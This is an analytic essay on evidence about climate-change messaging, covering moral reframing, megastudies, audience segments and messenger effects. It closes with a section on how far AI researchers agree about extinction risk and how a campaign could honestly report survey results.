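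To see which moral concerns environmentalists raise, coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on each one. Harm and care scored highest in both (3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the opinion pieces), and purity scored lowest (2.21 and 1.24). Feinberg and Willer therefore predicted that an appeal to purity would make conservatives more concerned about the environment.

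"The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes" (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans each read one text, about the destruction of the environment, its contamination or the history of neckties. Among the more conservative participants, those who read about contamination were more favorable to protecting the environment, and more convinced of global warming, than those who read either of the other texts. Their attitudes toward the environment no longer differed significantly from those of liberals.

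This result prompted much advice, but it has three weaknesses. First, few participants were conservative. The average score was 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The "conservative" results are estimates for someone one standard deviation above that average, at about 4.4, which is close to the scale's midpoint.

Comparing the purity text with the harm text also exaggerates the purity text's effect. Conservatives scored lower after reading about harm than after reading about neckties, and this accounts for between a third and a half of the difference between the two environmental texts. Compared with the necktie text, the purity text did not significantly increase conservatives' support for environmental laws (*p* = 0.07).

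Finally, the two texts described different problems. The purity version came with pictures of smog, garbage and a person drinking dirty water, while the harm version showed tree stumps, a barren reef and land cracked by drought. People may object to filthy drinking water without thinking of purity as a moral value, and in Gallup's 2017 figures the parties were already less divided over polluted water than over global warming.

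### The ten most-cited messages

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested whether purity and other well-known appeals work in a large new sample, and whether those designed for conservatives work best on conservatives. The researchers first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found limited evidence that these persuaded people. They then compared the ten most-cited strategies in a sample of 13,544 Americans. This comparison was a registered report, whose plan a journal accepted in August 2023.

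Six of the ten messages significantly changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Their effects varied little by party, which contradicts the theory that messages need to match an audience's politics. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

A summary on Fabio Giglietto's website gives results for individual messages. These figures are second-hand, so they are less certain than the overall findings.

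| Outcome | Message with the largest reported effect | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Scientific consensus | +3.1 |
| Concern | Purity | +2.5 |
| Intention to act politically | Preserving the existing system | +3.7 |
| Donations | None increased them | −4.0 after the same consensus message |

Other accounts support parts of this table. Stanford Woods Institute's *How to talk about climate change across political divides* reports that messages about scientific agreement were the most effective at convincing people that temperatures have risen. ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study adds that the most successful messaging also prepared readers for false claims that scientists are still debating the issue, and that the purity message did well.

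Neither account mentions the fall in donations, which may be a fluke. With ten messages tested, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 40%. Some readers may have felt that a cause backed by nearly every scientist didn't need their money, but nobody has shown this. Even if the true effect was zero, the message that increased belief the most did not increase donations.

According to the summary on Giglietto's website, messages that changed one attitude tended to change the others, but those that changed attitudes most were no better at raising donations. A fundraiser therefore couldn't use a message's effect on opinion to predict how much money it would raise. This may be because people can give a higher rating without spending any money.

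### Seventeen messages and a request to act

Goldwert and colleagues ran a megastudy to test which messages get people to campaign, write letters and give money. The table shows the main results as differences in points, on scales from 0 to 100, between people who received each message and people who watched a video about tying knots.

| Message | Who | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Everyone | Public advocacy | +10 |
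| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Everyone | Political advocacy | +6 |
| Purity | Everyone | Financial advocacy | +6 |
| Purity | Everyone | Share of $10 donated | +7 |
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Democrats | Public advocacy | +9 |
| Purity | Republicans | Financial advocacy | +7 |

The efficacy message was about successful campaigns and the rewards of joining them. Its 10-point gain was in an average score that combines newsletter sign-ups and video sharing with promises to attend marches and talk about the climate.

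The purity result among Republicans is encouraging because most of the other messages had limited effects on them. But only about 360 Republicans saw each message, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 11 points. The purity message also mixes purity with patriotism, in phrases like "America's pristine nature" and "our nation's greatest wonders", so we can't tell which of the two appealed to people.

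Two popular messages, one about the economic and health benefits of climate action and one about Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions, did no better than the knot-tying video on any kind of advocacy. A third, which presented climate change as a threat to health, seemed to increase financial advocacy, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

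### Why only one study increased donations

Both megastudies tested a purity message. Goldwert and colleagues found that it increased donations (*d* = 0.18), and Voelkel and colleagues did not. The size of the second study doesn't explain the difference, because it had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10, according to the summary on Giglietto's website. It also seems unlikely that skeptics of moral reframing wrote a poor version of the message, because Willer, who helped develop the technique, worked on both studies.

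The tasks participants had to do are a better explanation. In Goldwert and colleagues' study, each message took four or five minutes, and many included a writing exercise. The purity message asked people to write about whether America's natural world should be kept pure and sacred. Someone who has just argued for protecting the national parks may feel inconsistent keeping the whole $10. Voelkel and colleagues tested what they call short-form messages. Willer told the Stanford Woods Institute that advocates should expect only modest effects from a single, relatively short message.

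However, a writing exercise isn't enough to make a message work, since the message about economic and health benefits included one and had no effect. Goldwert and colleagues found that the best messages still ranked highest after they adjusted for the time people spent. But they had designed all the messages to take about equally long, so we can infer little from this about how a 30-second text would compare with a five-minute one.

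The donation in Goldwert and colleagues' study also cost participants little. They decided how to split $10 between themselves and an environmental organization, but the researchers carried out the decisions of only 100 randomly chosen people. Because the study had more than 31,000 participants, choosing to give away the full $10 cost each person about three cents on average. The researchers also promised to double the donations if at least half of participants gave $5 or more. A message that increases donations under these conditions might not increase them among people who are certain to pay.

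The two studies also tested mostly different ideas. Voelkel and colleagues chose theirs by how often researchers had cited them, whereas Goldwert and colleagues asked experts for messages that would produce action. The efficacy message even praised demonstrations and donations shortly before participants could commit to them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same purity text, asking a random half to write about it, and telling a random half of each group that their donation would definitely be carried out. Until someone runs it, the claim that purity appeals raise money rests on one exploratory analysis, in which participants did a five-minute exercise just before an inexpensive request.

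### Do competing messages cancel out?

Outside an experiment, people who hear that climate policy will create jobs also hear that it will destroy them. McCright and colleagues added a 142-word passage denying human-caused climate change to half of their articles. The passage reduced the effects of the economic and security frames by about a third, leaving gains of 0.83 and 0.66 points on the beliefs those frames addressed. The health frame's small effect was no longer significant.

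The denial passage also changed general climate opinion more than the four positive frames did. The published coefficients imply that it lowered belief in climate change by 0.58 points out of 7 among extremely conservative people and 0.28 among moderates, with no drop among extremely liberal people. This isn't a like-for-like comparison of frames, because the passage disputed the facts while the positive articles mostly added reasons to act on them. Still, the result suggests that communicators gain little from choosing which points to emphasize if their audience comes to doubt the evidence.

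In *Attitude Change in Competitive Framing Environments*, Nisbet, Hart and colleagues (2013) expected a frame to have less effect when people also saw a competing one, but found a stranger pattern. They surveyed 594 Americans twice, about four weeks apart. Just before the second survey, some watched a 45-second video calling for climate policy on environmental or national security grounds, and others watched both that video and one about the policy's economic costs. A control group watched neither.

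The single video had no detectable effect on support for climate policy, so there was no effect for the opposing video to cancel. Seeing both videos didn't change average support either, but it raised support among more open-minded people by about 2 points on a scale from 8 to 56. The researchers suggest that hearing both sides led these people to weigh the benefits more carefully. That is possible, but only about 200 people saw both videos, and the study's measure of open-mindedness was crude, with just three survey questions. The finding needs replication before communicators rely on it as a reason to present opposing views alongside their own.

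*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments, with 1,664 Americans in total, that justified climate policy by its benefits for the economy, the community or health. None of these frames increased support significantly compared with the usual justification of reducing climate risks, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious. Bernauer and McGrath argue that participants arrive "pre-treated", having already heard so many competing claims from both sides that one more paragraph can't add much.

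Bernauer and McGrath's results are compatible with the small gains that Voelkel and colleagues found. They compared one argument for climate policy with another, while Voelkel and colleagues compared messages with a control group. Several arguments could each do 2 points better than a control group without doing better than one another.

### One text and a whole campaign

If people are pre-treated, meaning they have already seen similar messages, experiments may understate what campaigns achieve. Suppose the first ten advertisements a voter sees raise her support by 5 points in total, and the eleventh adds 0.1. An experiment that tests only the eleventh will find almost no effect, even though the campaign raised her support. That result would still be the right guide for someone deciding whether to pay for a twelfth.

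Jan Voelkel compares a single message to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change but doesn't produce a lasting improvement. His team plans to test the most effective approaches in field experiments. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* provides some evidence that campaigns can reach skeptical audiences. It describes a study in which online messages tailored to Republican ideals increased Republican voters' understanding of climate change. But to attribute the increase to the tailoring, researchers would also have to show similar voters an untailored campaign.

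Experiments can overstate a campaign's effect too. Participants are paid to read the whole message and answer questions within minutes, whereas most people scroll past an advertisement and decide weeks later whether to donate or vote. Repetition would have to make up for inattention and forgetting, and neither megastudy tested whether it does.

### What remains of tailoring by party

Tailoring messages by party helps only if the best message for Republicans differs from the best one for Democrats. If a purity appeal raises concern by 3 points in both parties and a health appeal raises it by 2, a campaign should send everyone the purity appeal.

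The evidence on attitudes favors sending everyone the same message. According to the summary on Giglietto's website, only 12 of 90 tests in the Voelkel study showed a significant difference between the parties. Chance alone would produce four or five, so some of the differences may be real. But they are too few to justify writing separate messages as a general rule.

The case for tailoring is stronger when the aim is action. Democrats responded to many of Goldwert and colleagues' messages and Republicans to few, so a campaign that tests its appeals only on sympathetic audiences could easily choose one that has no effect on Republicans. The purity message is the best candidate for reaching Republicans, but it raised financial advocacy by 6 points in the whole sample and 7 among Republicans, so it looks more like a good message for everyone than one that works especially well on conservatives.

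People's prior concern may be more useful to know than their party. In the Voelkel study, prior concern made a significant difference in 26 of 90 tests, more than twice as many as party did, and people who were already concerned tended to shift more.

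## Dividing the audience and choosing the speaker

A campaign could divide its audience by prior concern, or by the values behind that concern, instead of by party. In this approach, called audience segmentation, researchers use a statistical procedure to group people who gave similar survey answers, then describe each group and advise communicators on how to address it.

The research organization More in Common grouped more than 10,000 Britons by applying k-means clustering to their answers to questions about their identity and basic beliefs. In this method, researchers choose the number of groups, and a computer places that many starting points among the answers. The computer assigns each person to the nearest point, moves each point to the average answers of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

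Sorting people by their survey answers produces groups even if the public has no distinct groups. Suppose twelve people rate their worry about the climate, each giving a different number from 1 to 12. The best division into three groups is 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. This puts the person who answered 4 with the person who answered 1 rather than the person who answered 5, who is a much closer match. Giving each group a name and a portrait could easily make an even spread of opinion look like three kinds of people.

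### Six groups of Americans

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities used a fall 2008 survey of climate beliefs, values, behavior and policy preferences to identify six groups. The descriptions below come from *Global Warming's Six Americas*, and the group sizes, for October 2023, come from *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2023*, both from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication.

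| Group | Typical view | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Global warming is an urgent, human-caused threat | 28% |
| Concerned | It is serious, but distant in time and place | 29% |
| Cautious | Undecided whether it is happening, human-caused or serious | 15% |
| Disengaged | Know little about it and rarely hear of it | 6% |
| Doubtful | It isn't happening or is a natural cycle | 11% |
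| Dismissive | It isn't happening, and many call it a hoax | 11% |

The descriptions suggest what to tell each group. Most of the Alarmed, for example, don't know what they or anyone else can do, so instructions would probably help them more than another warning.

But people move between the groups. The Alarmed grew from 15% of adults in 2013 to 33% in September 2021, then fell to 26% by December 2022, according to the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022*. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 7-point fall. The groups therefore describe people's current opinions better than they describe lasting types of person.

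Group membership is also strongly correlated with party. In October 2023, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were Alarmed or Concerned. Still, a campaign that ignored all Republicans would miss that 28%.

Since 2018, researchers have been able to sort people with four questions that ask how important global warming is to them, how worried they are about it, how much they think it will harm them personally, and how much they think it will harm future generations. The test is thus close to a scale of concern divided into six groups. The groups can hardly predict responses better than the four answers themselves, and may do worse, because they treat everyone within a group as the same.

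### Seven groups of Britons

Grouping people by their general values could in principle add information, because people can be equally worried about the climate for different reasons. The charity Climate Outreach uses seven such groups, which More in Common updated in 2025. The figures in the table come from Climate Outreach's *The Seven British Segments*.

| Group | Share | Climate views | What affects their trust in a speaker |
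|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Activists | 12% | 85% worried | 82% favor people with high-quality experience in the field; 70% would not trust a politician |
| Incrementalist Left | 21% | 76% worried | 72% favor experience in the field; 59% favor easy language |
| Established Liberals | 9% | 73% worried | 42% favor experience of running a successful business |
| Sceptical Scrollers | 10% | 58% worried | Unusually likely to count any trait against a speaker |
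| Rooted Patriots | 20% | 65% worried | 59% favor experience in the field; 53% favor someone who understands normal life |
| Traditional Conservatives | 8% | 42% not worried | 52% favor independence from politics and business; 45% trust farmers |
| Dissenting Disruptors | 20% | 43% worried | 62% favor someone who understands normal life; 53% favor experience in the field |

Campaigners can use some of these differences. Dissenting Disruptors are the only group whose main worry is rising bills, while half of Progressive Activists worry about hardship for the world's poorest people. But the similarities are at least as striking. Harm to nature is the most common worry in most of the groups, and experience in the field appeals to majorities of groups as different as Progressive Activists and Dissenting Disruptors. An experienced flood engineer who speaks plainly might appeal to nearly everyone.

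More in Common's groupings of the British public changed considerably between 2020 and 2025, although it had described the original portrait as "more long-lasting" than typical surveys. Only the Progressive Activists and Established Liberals stayed largely the same. The Incrementalist Left combines parts of three older groups, and the Sceptical Scrollers are largely new. Climate Outreach points to the pandemic, the cost of living and other upheavals since 2020 as reasons for the change. If such events can change the groups this quickly, the groups reflect more than deep and lasting values.

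It is also unclear how much more useful the British groups are than party affiliation for dividing an audience. More in Common's *The Seven Segments* argues that the divisions between the groups cut across party lines. Yet in a presentation on solar energy, More in Common labeled the Progressive Activists "Corbynites" (after the former Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn), the Traditional Conservatives "Shire Tory" and the Dissenting Disruptors "Populist Right". A reader who knows British politics could guess from these labels how most members of the three groups vote.

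### What would show that segments help

As with parties, separate messages make sense only if the best message differs between segments. Suppose two segments are the same size and an experiment finds these changes in support for a climate policy.

| | Segment X | Segment Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | +4 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Message B to everyone | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| Best message for each segment | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |

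Tailoring raises the average by one point here. If the campaign puts a quarter of each segment in the wrong group, the average falls to 3.0, which halves the gain. Outside a survey, campaigns usually have to guess people's segments from their age, address or browsing, so errors on this scale are plausible.

A convincing test would record people's party, prior concern and audience segment before showing them randomly assigned messages. The researchers would use half of the sample to find the best message for each party, each level of concern and each segment. In the other half, they would compare those three ways of tailoring with sending everyone the single best message. Segmentation would be worth the trouble if tailoring by segment worked better than the other three approaches.

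Such a test needs a very large sample. The megastudy of the ten most-cited climate messages had about 1,230 participants per message if it divided them equally. The Disengaged are 6% of the public, so about 74 of those participants would belong to that group. Comparing 74 people with 74 others gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is at least about 0.46, which is far larger than the usual effect of a climate message. The megastudy also found that prior concern mattered more often than party. This modestly supports dividing people by concern, but it is not evidence that dividing them into seven value groups would work even better.

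### Expertise, shared identity and speaking against one's own side

A messenger effect occurs when people respond differently to the same message because of who delivers it. Listeners have reason to care who is speaking, because an expert is more likely to know the answer, and someone who shares their background or politics is less likely to want to exploit or belittle them.

American voters seem to trust both experts and people they know. In April 2026, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication found that 71% of registered voters trusted climate scientists as a source of information about global warming and 69% trusted family and friends. Primary care doctors (65%) and television weather reporters (63%) ranked well above national news organizations (46%), AI chatbots (24%) and social media posts (18%).

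These answers about trust don't measure how much a messenger influences people. People who already accept climate science will say they trust climate scientists, and someone who trusts their doctor may still think the doctor should stick to medicine.

A speaker can also be persuasive because the message goes against the interests of their own side. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that climate change seriously threatens her state, and then hears a senator say it does. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely the senator was to say so even if it were not true. The last column is calculated using Bayes' theorem.

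| Speaker | Chance of the warning if the threat is real | Chance if it is not | Voter's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic senator | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Republican senator | 30% | 5% | 72% |
| Republican senator who she thinks has changed sides | 95% | 90% | 31% |

A Republican senator's warning about climate change is much stronger evidence than a Democrat's because he would rarely give it without good reason. This is true even though neither senator is a climate expert, and it doesn't require the voter to be a Republican. Comparing audiences can therefore help show why a Republican speaker is persuasive. If he persuades people through shared identity, he should do better than a Democrat only among Republicans, but if he persuades them by speaking against his own side, he should do better among everyone.

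To test this, an experimenter would give all participants the same words and change only the speaker's name and party. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland found that a climate appeal can be more effective when it comes from Republican or military leaders, which fits both explanations. For military leaders, a third possible explanation is that people may regard them as experts on threats.

In Climate Outreach's British focus groups, members of the Incrementalist Left, the Traditional Conservatives and the Dissenting Disruptors all spoke well of the broadcaster David Attenborough or his programs. A few remarks are weak evidence, but they suggest that a speaker known for decades of largely nonpartisan work can get a hearing from people who agree on little else.

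### Scientists who recommend policies

Climate scientists have the expertise, but they may lose trust if they also tell people what to do. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for the megastudy of 20 ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists, cites an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020). Participants trusted climate scientists less after receiving a message about the need to change individual behavior or public policy.

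Some of them may have decided that the scientists were activists who had chosen their conclusions in advance. Others may have disliked the proposed changes and blamed the people whose research led to them. To tell these reactions apart, researchers could attribute the same recommendation to a mayor. If trust in climate scientists fell just as much, the recommendation would be the problem, and scientists would gain little by letting others make it.

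Three-quarters of Progressive Activists and 69% of the Incrementalist Left told Climate Outreach they were more inclined to trust people who take the grave threat of climate change seriously. Some of them might trust a scientist less if she sounds neutral about the danger.

Other research suggests that how scientists present their work can affect trust. *Preregistration* cites experiments in which admitting the limits of one's knowledge increased trust in an invented climate scientist and an invented virologist. Open research practices and successful replications increased trust in scientists generally. Presenting both sides of an argument made scientists seem more expert. Communicating uncertainty has tended to help, but in some studies it did harm. These results may not carry over to climate scientists, because most of this work concerns scientists in general and people consistently trust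 climate scientists somewhat less.

The megastudy will compare 20 approaches specific to climate scientists. The researchers chose them from more than 100 proposals and published their plan in April 2026. Participants will rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness from 0 to 100, and the average of the four ratings is the main outcome. Participants will also divide real money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society. A week later, the researchers will again question the control group and the groups that received the five most effective approaches.

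In one of the texts, a television meteorologist, Jennifer Rukavina, and a former Republican congressman, Bob Inglis, explain why they stopped doubting climate change. Another points out that insurance companies rely on climate projections, which is also persuasive because an insurer loses money if it gets the risk wrong. A third presents climate science as evidence for holding wealthy emitters accountable. If scientists lose trust by taking a political side, this text should do worse among Republicans than a plain account of how scientists measure the climate.

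Even if the former skeptics' message clearly worked better, that would not prove that the speakers mattered, because the text also describes what changed their minds. A study would need a version with the same reasons and no names to separate the effect of the speakers from that of their reasons.

### Can campaigns find enough unlikely speakers?

One objection is that few Republican politicians will speak up for climate action, and those who do soon lose their standing with other Republicans. This matters because, as the last row of the senator example shows, the warning barely changes the voter's mind once she decides the senator would give it whatever the facts.

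Inglis lost his party's primary in 2010 after coming out in favor of climate action, although he had also angered conservatives by voting for the bank bailout. The Yale and George Mason survey of registered voters suggests that supporting climate action is still risky for Republican politicians, but that the risk depends on which Republicans they answer to.

| Registered voters | Prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming | Prefer one who opposes it | Doesn't matter |
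|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and moderate Republicans | 40% | not reported | 48% |
| Conservative Republicans | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| All registered voters | 58% | 14% | 28% |

Among conservative Republicans, opponents of climate action outnumber supporters two to one, which could be enough to decide a primary. But nearly half say the issue wouldn't affect their choice, so a senator who mentions climate occasionally and agrees with them on taxes and immigration might survive. Half also want to hear less about climate from candidates, so a politician who makes it a signature cause takes a bigger risk and gives listeners more reason to think he has changed sides.

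Campaigns can avoid the problem by recruiting people whose standing doesn't come from a party. There are far more doctors, farmers and weather reporters than Republican senators, and they can't lose their positions in a primary. In Britain they may be the better choice anyway, since only 4% of Traditional Conservatives trust politicians on climate change, while 45% trust farmers. Doctors lack the surprise of a partisan contradicting his own side, so campaigns that recruit them rely on expertise and familiarity instead.

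## How far experts agree about AI risk

Before a campaign can tell the public what AI experts think, it needs a claim on which they agree. The climate message reports agreement on one narrow claim, that humans are changing the climate. Warnings about AI combine at least four:

1. AI could cause severe harm, such as a million deaths.
2. AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
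3. Such an outcome is likely.
4. A particular policy, such as a pause in development, is justified.

An expert's estimate of the extinction risk from AI does not determine whether they support a pause in its development. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may oppose a pause because rival countries would carry on. Another expert may want a pause to protect jobs, even though they think extinction is a fantasy.

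### Signatures, surveys and findings

The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Someone could sign it while believing that extinction is possible but unlikely, and it doesn't propose any policy. A list of signatures can't show what share of experts agree, because nobody counts those who declined to sign or never saw the text. The Oregon petition on climate change, for example, has thousands of signatures, although nearly all climate scientists reject its claim.

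A survey can show what share of experts hold a view, at least among those who respond. The 97% figure for agreement on climate change comes from surveys of scientists and counts of what published papers conclude. Both are convincing because the scientists and the papers draw on physical evidence, which the IPCC reviews separately.

There are some similar reviews of AI risk. The International AI Safety Report catalogs threats ranging from biased algorithms to loss of control, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's brief on losing control of AI agents. Reviewers can assess incidents and experiments, but they have no past human extinction to study. Counting the papers that take a position would probably overstate agreement about AI risk, because researchers who think the danger is absurd have little reason to write a paper about it.

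### Severe harm

Experts seem to agree most about the first claim. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5% (95% confidence interval: 17% to 26%).

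"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these answers are weak evidence of how likely the experts think extinction is. The answers are also averages, which can hide disagreement. A panel would average 20% if one expert in five were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out.

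A consensus message needs to state the share of experts who agree, and two smaller surveys report such shares. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 70% of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey.

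### The 2023 survey on extinction

The most-cited evidence on expert views of extinction risk comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023, they invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. In one version of the main question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

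| Result | Share or probability |
|---|---|
| Median answer to that version (1,321 people) | 5% |
| Mean answer to that version | 16.2% |
| Median answers to the other two versions | 5% or 10% |
| Researchers who gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on the version | 41% to 51% |
| Researchers who gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of extinction | about 10% |
| Researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad | 68% |

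IFLScience quotes the team as saying that 41% to 51% chose "greater than" 10%, but those figures must include people who answered exactly 10%, because no version had a median above 10%.

The median and mean are far apart because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 90%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.4%, and four of the ten gave 10% or more. Without the most pessimistic researcher, the mean would be 8.2%. A campaigner could truthfully quote 5%, 16% or "four in ten", and each would leave a different impression.

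The response rate was also low, at 15%, so if half of those who took part gave 5% or more, they make up only 7.5% of the people invited. The rest may hold similar views, but the survey isn't proof of that. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives good reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that worried researchers skewed the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had hardly thought about the social impacts of such machines also gave a median of 5%.

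Selection can greatly affect survey results when organizers don't guard against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event began.

### Worried about something else

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the 2023 survey. In mid-2024, the team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

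The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity in a later decade can still worry more about fake news at the next election. The question was about people's greatest worry, so the answers can't show how many think extinction is possible. Both surveys also found that most researchers are optimistic overall. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 9% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

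Their survey is larger, with 4,260 responses analyzed, but its response rate was lower. They report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analyzed responses came from about 4% of the 99,516 people invited.

### Is it likely?

If "likely" means more likely than not, most researchers in the 2023 survey rejected the third claim. Forecasters have given even lower figures. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

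Such forecasts depend heavily on the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. This is a reason to treat the 2023 figures as out of date, since progress may be speeding up. In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

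Some prominent researchers have become more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. But individual estimates vary so widely that someone could pick one to support almost any conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% to 99.9%, from the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively.

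### The dissenters' case

LeCun argues that powerful AI will arrive gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Other skeptics say that AI has no drive to dominate because people design it, whereas evolution shaped living things to compete.

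Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions told researchers to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are, and that focusing on speculative dangers distracts from harms the public already cares about. One of their respondents was less afraid of a rogue superintelligence than of people using "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

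AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but says they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but not to present 5% as a scientific estimate of the danger.

### What the disagreement is about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. If speakers disagreed about everything equally, the two columns below would match.

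| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Climate scientists, by contrast, agree that humans are causing the warming they have already measured.

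Podcast guests don't represent AI researchers as a whole, and human reviewers checked how well the models extracted the arguments, which is easier than judging where two arguments conflict. Still, the finding is encouraging, because new evidence can settle a dispute about causes more easily than one about values. Settling it may take a long time, though. Koçak and colleagues cite a project in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months and their views hardly moved closer together.

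Experts may also disagree because some know less about AI safety than others. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have worried people, but people who were already worried were more likely to look for them.

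### Agreement on a policy

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow AI, not for a slowdown now, so someone who opposes a pause today could still sign it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more direct measure, a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. This is the best evidence of majority support for restraint, but "slowing or stopping" covers everything from an extra month of testing to a permanent ban, so support for any one policy is probably lower.

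Researchers also doubt that governments could write workable rules. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), 14 of them ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers were skeptical about defining red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to prevent.

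Other objections to a pause have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Telling him that most experts fear extinction would not answer that objection.

### What an honest message could say

The stronger the claim in a consensus message about AI, the fewer experts will agree with it. Nearly all experts might agree that extinction is possible, but so could someone who puts the chance at one in a million, so the public would learn very little from the message. A message that extinction is likely would alarm people, but most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't think it was likely.

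The strongest claim a campaign can honestly make about expert opinion is probably this: "In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more." It gives the survey's date and size, and presents the risk as a probability. It also shows that researchers were divided, since the other half put the chance at 5% or less. A campaign that said "AI experts agree that AI threatens human survival" would be claiming a consensus that the survey did not find.

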